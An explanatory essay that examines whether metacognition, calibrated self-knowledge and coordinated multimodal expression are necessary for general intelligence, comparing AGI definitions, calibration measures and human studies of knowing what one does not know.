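# Are Metacognition, Calibrated Self-Knowledge and Multimodal Expression Necessary for General Intelligence?

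## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

General intelligence is the capacity to do well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with that capacity. Researchers usually judge the capacity against human abilities. Most of the current debate about AGI is about large language models (LLMs), which are programs that generate language and other output. They learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, and often from images and sound.

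People in that debate often say that such models lack two human abilities. The first is metacognition, which means knowing about one's own cognitive processes and being able to monitor and control them. An everyday example is noticing that one does not know an answer. The second is using speech, gesture and bodily action together, as when someone giving directions points down a street while saying "left after the bank".

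### The argument and its premises

The usual argument is that people know what they do not know and fit their words to physical action, while AI systems do neither and so lack general intelligence. A software developer's blog post, *The Missing Piece of AGI* (2025), gives a popular version of the self-knowledge half, in which the missing piece is self-doubt. An academic survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), makes a related point, calling metacognition a "hallmark of intelligence" and adding that researchers often consider it missing from current systems.

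Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. People know what they do not know, and they coordinate words with action.
2. Current AI systems do neither.
3. Nothing can have general intelligence without these abilities.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that experiments can test. Premise 3 is a claim of necessity, which test scores alone could not establish. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 without premise 1. Premise 1 makes premise 3 somewhat more plausible, because people are the clearest case of general intelligence we have, and whatever abilities they have can look like requirements.

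That is a weak inference, since people also sleep and forget names. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue against it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have through biological evolution, and find many familiar human qualities inessential. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, a passage quoted by the philosophy site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. An opponent can answer that we formed the concept of intelligence from human intelligence, so human features deserve more weight than accidents of evolution would, but that doesn't settle which features matter.

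Many writers who accept premise 2 never assert premise 3. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI systems have become smart without becoming wise, and that they struggle particularly with metacognition. They conclude that better metacognition would make the systems more robust in new environments, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. A forum post, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, starts from a similar observation and also recommends improving metacognition. These are reasons to improve metacognition, but they don't show that a system without it lacks general intelligence. Anyone who cites them for that conclusion has to supply premise 3 separately.

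### Metacognition as monitoring and control

In 1979 the psychologist John Flavell defined metacognition as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on metacognition). He formed the word by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for talking about a language. His definition identifies the subject matter but doesn't include a mechanism, which Nelson and Narens supplied in *Metamemory* (1990).

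Nelson and Narens divide cognitive processes into two levels. The object level does the remembering, reading or calculating, and the meta level contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, the meta level receives information about how things are going at the object level. In control, the meta level starts, continues, stops or changes a process at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The object level has no model of the meta level. Control brings back no information, so a system that could only issue commands could not detect whether they had worked. Nelson and Narens cite a demonstration by Conant and Ashby (1970) for the claim that a controller needs a model of what it controls. That demonstration concerns steering a process from one state to another and is not a theorem about general intelligence.

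Nelson and Narens's running example is a student preparing for an exam. She decides how well she must know each item, allowing for some forgetting. They call this target her norm of study. After working on an item, she judges how well she has learned it. If her judgement falls short of the norm, she spends more time on the item, perhaps with a different technique, and judges again. She stops when her judgement reaches the norm.

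Several distinct judgements can feed this loop. Before studying, people predict which items will be easy to learn. During or after study, they predict whether they will later remember what they can now recall. When they cannot recall an answer, they judge whether they know it anyway (the "feeling of knowing"). After giving an answer, they judge how confident they are in it. Nelson and Narens report that the first three judgements, which are predictive, do not correlate highly with one another. Anyone who claims that a person or a program has or lacks metacognition therefore needs to specify which judgement they mean.

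The model does not require monitoring to be accurate. In one of Nelson and Narens's experiments, students told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall later recalled 49% of the items. Their monitoring was poor, but it still controlled their behavior, because it led them to stop studying. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports of their own mental states the way an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need measuring along with its valid output.

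The model also implies nothing about consciousness. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, explicitly adopt the functional reading for AI. They define metacognition as a capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, without assuming subjective awareness. They count monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result for later evaluation or control. A researcher might be able to predict an error from signs in an AI system's internal activity, but if the system itself does not use those signs, it has no metacognition of that error under this restriction.

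Some philosophers require more than this. The encyclopedia describes two camps. One, which includes Peter Carruthers, counts uncertainty as metacognitive only when the thinker explicitly judges that they are uncertain. The other also counts feelings, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue, and so credits infants and some animals with metacognition. Critics of this looser view ask why keeping one's balance wouldn't also qualify, since it involves monitoring and correction too. The usual reply is that metacognition assesses the quality of information-seeking activities such as remembering, categorising and solving problems. This reply can also be used to defend the functional sense, which requires neither an explicit belief about one's mind nor a conscious feeling.

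AI researchers use the word "metacognition" loosely, and this causes more trouble than the philosophical dispute does. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition for LLMs and note that authors often use the word for simple revision of an output after feedback. Johnson and colleagues mean something much richer when they find AI lacking in metacognition, including intellectual humility, seeking out other perspectives and balancing conflicting interests. They grant that current models have rudimentary forms of metacognition, such as judging whether a step led in the right direction on easier mathematics problems. Two writers can therefore agree on everything the models do and still disagree about premise 2.

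### Calibration is different from sensitivity

The Association for Psychological Science, in *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, describes metacognition as "being aware of what you don't know". The phrase covers two skills, and it is possible to have either one while entirely lacking the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When the match is exact, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average.

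Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Anna reports 70% confidence in every answer. Ben reports 95% confidence in each of his right answers and 85% in each of his wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses a case much like Ben's.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | none | 22 points |
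| Chance that confidence picks out the right answer from a random pair, one right and one wrong | 50% (a coin toss) | 100% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.2185 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated because she knows her success rate, but she has no sensitivity because she can't tell which of her answers are wrong. Ben has perfect sensitivity because he is less confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, but he is badly overconfident.

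The last row shows how a single number can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Fleming and Lau describe how it breaks into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

Here O is the variability of the outcomes, which depends only on accuracy and equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both people. C is the calibration error, and R is the resolution, which measures how much success rates differ between confidence levels. Anna has C = 0 and R = 0. Ben's calibration error is 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.85 − 0)² = 0.2185, and his resolution is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21. Their overall scores are close, 0.21 for Anna and 0.2185 for Ben, because Ben's resolution almost offsets his calibration error, while Anna has neither.

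The difference matters when Anna and Ben may abstain, that is, decline to answer instead of guessing. If they answer only when they are more than 90% confident, Ben gives his 70 right answers and withholds the 30 wrong ones. If the threshold is 80%, he gives all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones. Anna answers nothing at either threshold, and no other threshold would help her, because it would let through all her answers or none. Useful abstention therefore requires both sensitive monitoring and a suitable rule for acting on it.

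Sensitivity tends to rise when the task gets easier, so researchers also compute metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to the level that task performance would allow. All of these measures require confidence judgements on many separate questions. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall self-rating, such as a mark out of ten for one's own memory, cannot distinguish real insight from a modest or boastful temperament. By the same reasoning, a standing notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is not evidence that the chatbot has metacognition.

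They also warn against treating sensitivity as a measure of consciousness. A person who hallucinates a target may report it wrongly and with great confidence, so their measured sensitivity would be low even though the experience was vivid.

### Two things called multimodal expression

The second ability in the argument, multimodal expression, also needs to be divided in two. Coordinated expression means timing and fitting speech, gesture and bodily action to one another in pursuit of one aim. Multimodal generation means producing output in several media, such as text, speech, images, music and video.

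AI researchers generally use "multimodal" to refer to the types of media involved. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) introduces multi-modal models in terms of the kinds of data an agent must process beyond ordinary language, such as visual information, spreadsheets and computer code. This usage does not concern the timing of gesture and speech, such as whether someone points at the same moment as they say "that".

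A system could have coordinated expression without multimodal generation, or the reverse. A reception robot with forty stock sentences and one arm might point at the correct door exactly as it says "through there", and wait if the visitor looks away, yet be unable to draw a picture or write a tune. Another program might produce an essay, a song and a short film on request, each as a separate file, without ever having to fit a movement to a word in front of a listener. Similarly, most people gesture fluently while they talk, but few can compose music or make a film. So a model's success with images and video doesn't settle a claim about coordinated expression, and a robot's clumsiness doesn't count against a claim about multimodal generation.

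### Four senses of "necessary"

Premise 3 is ambiguous too. "Necessary" can mean at least four things here, and different evidence counts against each.

Someone may mean that metacognition is part of the definition of general intelligence, as being unmarried is part of the definition of a bachelor. Experiments on machines can't test that claim. The evidence against it would be how people use the term, such as working definitions that researchers accept but that omit metacognition, or agreed cases of general intelligence without it. Usage is mixed. A taxonomy from Google DeepMind includes metacognition, but a definition based on doing well across a wide range of tasks mentions neither metacognition nor gesture, so anyone who accepts that definition needs another reason to call them necessary. An advocate can stipulate that general intelligence includes metacognition, but then "AI lacks general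 intelligence" means little more than that AI lacks metacognition, and nobody learns from it what the system can or cannot do.

The claim might instead be about what intelligence consists of, which the definition of the word may not reveal. People used the word "water" for millennia without knowing that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. A claim of this kind would be refuted by a person, animal or machine that performs well across a wide range of tasks but that tests show lacks the supposedly necessary ability. One example would be a person who lost the ability through injury but whose general performance remained intact.

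This sense is easy to confuse with a causal one. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that interaction with others can play in social understanding. An enabling factor is causally necessary for a process without being part of it, as oxygen is for thinking. Philosophers use the term "causal-constitutive fallacy" for mistaking a cause of a process for part of it. For instance, evidence that gesturing helps speakers think does not show that thinking partly consists of gesturing.

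The ability may also be necessary for acquiring general intelligence, though perhaps not for keeping it. An adult who loses the ability and stays generally intelligent would count against the constitutive claim but not against this one. A counterexample to this claim would be a person or system that became generally intelligent without ever having the ability. The requirement may also differ between learners. Children might need to point at and handle things to learn what words mean, while a program reaches a similar competence from text. One generally intelligent program that learned this way would refute the claim that all learners need the ability, but the claim about children could still be true.

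The most modest reading is that some tasks require the ability in question. A quiz that deducts points for wrong answers rewards knowing when to pass, and demonstrating a knot to a beginner requires hands and words together. Something that succeeded at the same task without the ability would refute the claim. Claims like these are the most likely to be true, but they give the least support to the view that the ability is necessary for general intelligence, because something can do well across a very wide range of tasks and still fail at some.

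Johnson and colleagues, however, offer material for a stronger version of the claim. They discuss problems that analysis cannot solve, because the values at stake share no common scale or because the situation is far outside past experience. In such cases rules of thumb conflict ("look before you leap" against "he who hesitates is lost"), and the thinker needs some way to choose between them. In their example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she recognises that he knows more about the patient's history than she does. If unfamiliar problems generally require such choices, metacognition is hard to dismiss as a requirement of only a few special tasks, because coping with unfamiliar tasks is part of what general intelligence means. It remains open whether the choice requires a judgement about one's own thinking, or whether a sufficiently well-trained habit would work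 equally well.

None of the four readings specifies how much of the ability is necessary. Human self-knowledge is imperfect. Fleming and Lau quote the early psychologist Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, find that people and LLMs can sometimes appear quite aligned in their metacognitive capacities, though many differences remain. If the standard is flawless self-knowledge, people fail it, and the argument implies that they lack general intelligence too. If any confidence signal better than chance is enough, quite simple programs may pass. To exclude machines but not people, the argument needs a threshold between these standards and a human baseline, which is the scores of a stated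 group of people on the same task under the same conditions.

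## Do definitions of general intelligence require these abilities?

General intelligence has no universally accepted definition that could supply the threshold the argument needs. Of six prominent definitions, three include self-knowledge and three leave it out. They also differ over speech, images and movement, but none requires a system to match its gestures to its words.

### From self-understanding to achieving goals

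In 2001 Shane Legg, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's description of an AGI system, which has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve many kinds of complex problem, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. The description does not mention any kind of output. It also does not specify how much self-understanding is reasonable, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

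Legg himself helped write a very different definition that appeared in the same year. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate, within some technical limits on reward. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 5-bit description 1/32, so simple environments count for more.

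The formula does not refer to how the agent chooses its actions. An agent with no self-knowledge scores as high as any other agent that collects the same rewards, and speech or pictures matter only where they earn reward. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "non-anthropocentric", meaning that it is not modelled on human beings. They also point out that it is only asymptotically computable. A program can get closer to the true value by running longer, but there is no straightforward way to turn the formula into a practical test.

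Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the one that needed fewer games is more intelligent. Although he wants researchers to compare general AI with human intelligence, his definition does not mention self-knowledge, and the kinds of output a system must produce depend entirely on which tasks are included.

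In Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that metacognitive capabilities are "key prerequisites" for generality. Their two examples are learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. Only the second is clearly metacognition in the sense of monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, because a system could learn a new task simply by adjusting to feedback, without estimating how well it was doing. Morris and colleagues use the word so broadly that they also find a metacognitive requirement in a definition by Murray Shanahan that mentions only learning.

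"Levels of AGI" treats the ability to perform physical tasks as something that makes a system more general, but not as a prerequisite for AGI. It allows that a system might need a body to gain some knowledge of the world. A body would then be required for acquiring general intelligence by some routes, but would not be part of general intelligence itself. The paper also argues that definitions should concern what a system can do, not the process behind it, and explicitly excludes consciousness as a requirement. A system that reliably asks for help when it needs it would therefore meet the paper's metacognitive requirement, whatever internal process produces that behavior.

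### A score adapted from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It scores systems against this definition by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. It has ten components worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

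Metacognition is not one of the ten components or the narrower abilities within them. The closest item is avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It is part of memory retrieval and makes up 4% of the total.

| Part of the score | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing ability | 3% | 3% | 3% |
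| Producing images and short videos | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Voice quality and responsiveness | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| All ten components | 100% | 27% | 57% |

Avoiding hallucinations overlaps with metacognition but isn't the same thing. One of the sample questions asks what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, though he never campaigned there. A system could earn the credit by recognising that it has no memory of such a campaign and would remember one, which would be metacognition. It could also earn the credit by knowing Napoleon's career well enough to see the mistake directly.

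Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its limbs and sensors. One of their ten speed tests involves moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, which is the closest they come to testing movement. Their voice tests cover natural-sounding speech and conversation without long delays or excessive interruptions. These include some timing between speakers, but not the timing of words with gestures.

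The requirement for images and video is hard to reconcile with the standard of a well-educated adult. One sample task is to generate a short video of somebody typing on a keyboard. An adult could film this, but nobody can produce video directly, as a model does. Similarly, a well-educated adult who cannot speak would lose marks for voice and could never reach 100%. We already recognise people who lack these abilities as generally intelligent, although the items may belong in a useful description of AI capabilities.

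The published scores are also old. In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a 2025 model's score and not an estimate for current systems.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions how much support the human research gives the score. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory was developed independently of AI, but how to adapt the tests, what weights to use and where to set the pass mark were decided later. It is also an open question whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine as in a person, and validating the test on people can't answer it. These doubts apply particularly to the 4% for hallucinations. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten components equally to emphasise breadth and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, so the 4% does not measure how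 much avoiding hallucinations contributes to intelligence.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Metacognition is much more prominent in the 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these building blocks.

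Their account of metacognition keeps monitoring and control, the two halves of Nelson and Narens's model, and adds self-knowledge, which covers one's limitations, ways of learning, memory contents and habits. Monitoring means judging how likely an answer is to be right, how well one has learned something, whether one has made an error and where a piece of information came from. Control means using those judgements to correct errors and choose how to study. Learning is a separate faculty, so learning new tasks does not by itself count as metacognition, though it apparently could under Morris and colleagues' broader usage.

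The boundaries between faculties are still partly conventional. Burnell and colleagues remark that knowledge of one's own abilities could count as a special case of knowledge about the world, and that psychologists sometimes classify metacognitive control as an executive function. Someone could therefore list nine faculties, without a separate one for metacognition, and still test the same abilities.

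"Generation" covers the production of text, sound, actions and internal thoughts. Text includes ordinary language and computer code. The taxonomy lists speech under sound, including its clarity, rhythm, intonation and emotional expression, but does not list music. Actions include controlling a body or robot, operating a computer and using tools. The faculty concerns how well a system executes an output, and the taxonomy treats deciding what to do separately.

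The DeepMind taxonomy leaves out image generation, which Burnell and colleagues mention as a capability that AI systems have and humans don't. In Hendrycks and colleagues' score, the same ability counts for 3% towards matching a human adult. The taxonomy includes motor control, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. It also includes combining information from several senses and reading other people's body language, but these concern what a system takes in, and it has no entry for producing speech and gesture together.

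Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol for testing a system. Evaluators would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, evaluators would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. This would produce a profile of ten scores, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

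When Burnell and colleagues published the protocol in March 2026, some of the tests it required did not exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named metacognition as one of the five abilities with the largest evaluation gap and announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes to create tests for them.

In the full paper, Burnell and colleagues offer their list of ten key faculties as a hypothesis. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for artificial systems, and that artificial systems have cognitive processes that people lack. They also say that researchers still need to show how the faculties relate to practical performance. But they state that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. These positions are compatible if "the generality of human intelligence"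 means the full range of human abilities, because a system could fall short of that range and still have general intelligence in a broader sense.

The six definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | Does it require self-knowledge? | What outputs does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Yes, to "a reasonable degree" | None in particular |
| Legg and Hutter | Not mentioned | Whatever actions earn reward |
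| Chollet | Not mentioned | Whatever the chosen tasks need |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, including knowing when to ask for help | Non-physical tasks; no body required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not by name; avoiding hallucinations is worth 4% | Text, speech, images and short videos; no motor skill |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, as one of ten faculties, offered as a hypothesis | Text, speech, actions and thoughts; image generation not included |

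### The scoring rule can matter more than the list

Two people who agree on a list of abilities can still disagree about whether a system is generally intelligent if they combine the results differently. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on nine of the ten DeepMind faculties and at the 20th percentile on metacognition. Its average is (9 × 99 + 20) / 10 = 91.1, so it passes under a rule that requires an average of 90. But it fails if the rule requires at least the human median on all ten faculties, however much it improves on the other nine.

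*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the assumption, built into averages, that strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem in their own score. They note that a system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and would then have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the full profile of scores as well as the total.

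This problem matters in practice when people use the total score as a milestone. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a 50% probability that an AI system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% probability by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). A system that got no marks for avoiding hallucinations and full marks for everything else would score 96. That would meet Khoja's threshold, but not the 100 that the definition requires.

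Morris and colleagues' rule is ambiguous in a similar way. They grade systems by comparing their performance on most cognitive tasks with that of adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent AGI", for example, requires at least the 50th percentile on most tasks. If the tasks were spread evenly across the faculties, the hypothetical system would probably qualify despite its poor metacognition. But Morris and colleagues also call metacognition a prerequisite, without specifying a minimum level. Whether the system counts as AGI depends on whether the percentile rule or the prerequisite takes priority.

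Requiring the median on every faculty avoids compensation, but many people would fail. By definition, about half of the human sample falls below the median on metacognition and would fail on that faculty alone. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the true proportion would be higher, but it couldn't exceed about half. Such a rule can show that a system matches a typical person on every faculty, but it can't test for having general intelligence at all unless we accept that most people lack it.

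Burnell and colleagues predict that a system below the median on one or more faculties would struggle in at least some real situations, and that a system above the median on all ten would do well in many. They don't call either system AGI. Anyone who wants to require metacognition for general intelligence would need to set the threshold much lower than the median. A system at the 20th percentile outperforms one adult in five, so a threshold that excludes it would exclude those adults too.

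### The dispute in Nature

The choice of standard was also central to a 2026 dispute in the journal Nature. It began in February, when Chen and colleagues argued that generally intelligent machines already exist. Part of their evidence is machines' success on the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through a text conversation.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply, the academics Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that success on standard tests cannot establish this. Developers can train models on material that resembles the tests. Programs have also passed versions of the Turing Test by exploiting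 conversational tricks and gullible judges. Morris and colleagues had also concluded that the test often shows how easily people are fooled.

These are good reasons not to infer general intelligence from test scores alone. The critics support them with medical research by Gu and colleagues (2025), in which models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the data. If a model answers correctly without the information that the question depends on, its accuracy is weak evidence that it can use such information elsewhere.

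Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see significant returns. Slow adoption can have many causes besides limited intelligence. Morris and colleagues exclude deployment from their definition because legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use.

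The critics also object to judging intelligence by behavior. Pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs that contain people from photographs that don't, even new ones, without anything like human reasoning. The critics argue that a language model may likewise produce a human-like answer by a different process. In a comparison they describe, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident ratings.

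The reply comes closest to making metacognition a requirement when the critics count judgement and error correction among the core components of general intelligence. But they cite Legg and Hutter as a statement of the original standard, and that definition doesn't support them on this point, because its formula rewards results regardless of the process that produced them. An agent that achieved its goals across a wide range of environments would score highly even if it worked the way a pigeon does. The critics can consistently use that standard to argue that current models fail too often in unfamiliar conditions, but they need a different one to argue that models use the wrong kind of process.

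Early uses of the term AGI also set different standards, so someone who appeals to its original meaning can find support for requiring self-knowledge or for ignoring it. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book included self-understanding, but Legg and Hutter's definition from the same year did not. Gubrud, who had used the term a decade earlier without Legg's knowledge, required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed.

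### Can a definition settle what is necessary?

Researchers could define general intelligence by what it requires, as chemists define water by its composition, but they would first have to establish what it requires. Until then, adding metacognition to the definition only changes which systems count as generally intelligent.

Including self-knowledge in a definition of AGI may not change the verdict on whether AGI has arrived in the direction advocates expect. The consultancy Forrester expects the first stage of AGI to include identifying one's own knowledge gaps, though not reliably filling them. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concluded that the model met that standard. The main evidence was its score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which earlier leading models had scored about 1%. The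 score, which postdates the exchange in Nature, is a substantial result for flexibility on new tasks. It is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a player can win a game without being able to say which games it would lose. Still, Forrester's conclusion shows that a definition can include self-knowledge and be met by an existing model, if the bar is low enough.

The research behind the newer definitions doesn't yet establish which abilities are necessary either. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests largely on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. It measures how the tested abilities vary from person to person and isn't designed to identify which abilities a mind needs. If everyone needed an ability and had it to the same degree, it would produce no differences between people, so factor analysis would not detect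 it. The fact that Hendrycks and colleagues' list omits metacognition is therefore not evidence that general intelligence can do without it.

Burnell and colleagues' hypothesis is more useful here because it predicts that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can perform. Researchers could look for systems that do poorly on tests of metacognition and see which other tasks they fail. If such a system matched people across a very wide range of tasks, that would suggest metacognition could be removed from the list. If the prediction held, it would establish that some tasks require metacognition, the most modest of the four senses of "necessary". A stronger conclusion would require evidence that the failures extend across most kinds of task and that poor metacognition causes them.

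The definitions that omit self-knowledge leave the same question open. Legg and Hutter give no credit for self-knowledge as such, but an agent might still need it to earn reward in many different environments. In some environments, a wrong guess loses much more reward than asking for information does, so an agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong has an advantage. A learner that notices what it hasn't yet mastered might also score higher under Chollet's definition, because it can practice what helps most. Every high scorer could therefore turn out to have metacognition, even though neither definition includes it.

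## How well do people know what they do not know?

Experiments only partly support the argument's first premise, that people know what they do not know. People can usually tell which of their answers are more likely to be right. They are worse at judging how likely each one is, and they often misjudge how well they understand something or why they acted as they did.

### Sensing an answer that will not come

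Most people have felt that they know an answer they cannot recall. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the accuracy of this feeling in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. When participants could not recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it, and then took a recognition test. Their feelings were a relatively accurate guide to both successes and failures. Hart thought such monitoring useful because human memory is fallible. For example, it can help someone decide whether to keep trying to remember a name or look it up.

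In later experiments of this kind the effect was usually modest. People failed to recognise many answers they had expected to recognise, and recognised many they had not expected to. One explanation is that people judge whether they know an answer by how much related information comes to mind, such as the first letter of a name, because they cannot inspect their memory directly. That information is usually right, so the feeling of knowing is usually right too. But some questions bring wrong information to mind, which can produce both a wrong answer and a false feeling of knowing. Someone asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, may think of Sydney at once and feel sure of knowing the answer.

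People can also notice their own ignorance very quickly. In 1981 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed that people first search memory for anything relevant to a question. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. Otherwise they have to check whether what they found settles the question, which takes longer. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two questions. Asked in 1981 whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush, most people would have found nothing relevant and could have given up immediately. Asking whether Kiev is in Ukraine brings some geography to mind, which may or may not be enough to answer. As the theory predicts, Glucksberg and McCloskey found that relevant but uninformative facts slowed people's "don't know" responses. A search that finds nothing is therefore enough for a fast "don't know",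 without a catalogue of one's own knowledge.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Noticing doubt is useful only if people act on it. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 55 people answered 33 general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a standard piano has. For each one, they gave an answer, rated their confidence, and then either submitted the answer or withdrew it by clicking "I don't know". A right answer earned two pence, a wrong one cost two pence, and a withdrawn one had no effect.

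Participants withdrew 41% of their answers. Only 27% of the withdrawn answers were right, compared with 65% of those they submitted. Slightly under half of all their answers were right, so submitting everything would have left them about 1.5 pence in debt on average. By judging which answers to withdraw, they instead finished with an average of 10.8 pence.

In Ackerman's own experiments, different participants solved verbal analogies by choosing from four answers, and the option to withdraw an answer helped them less. Under the same payment rule, they withdrew only about one answer in eight. In one group, 48% of the withdrawn answers were right, so withdrawing them gained almost nothing. Ackerman also ran a pilot study with 30 people who started with the full bonus and lost money for each wrong answer. The safest policy was to withdraw every answer, but only five people withdrew more than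 half of theirs and nobody withdrew them all. Their use of "I don't know" did not follow the incentives closely, though they may have wanted to try the problems.

People have more trouble recognizing what they do not know when a wrong answer seems obvious. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In an earlier study that Ackerman describes, participants solved only about 35% of misleading problems like this one, yet chose "I don't know" for just 7%. On word puzzles that were hard but not misleading, they chose it about 25% of the time. People seem to abstain when they notice that they are struggling, and they do not feel that struggle when a wrong answer comes easily.

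The link between confidence and accuracy nevertheless holds across many tasks. *The Confidence Database* (Rahnev, Desender and colleagues, 2020) combines 145 datasets with 8,787 participants and almost four million trials. In a typical task, a person decides whether an item was on a list they studied earlier, then rates how sure they are. Rahnev and colleagues could test the link in 71 datasets, which covered 4,768 people. On average, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, and it went with lower accuracy for only 293 people, or 6.1%. About a third of those 293 had completed fewer than 50 trials, performed close to chance or given nearly the same rating every time, so some of these results may be flukes.

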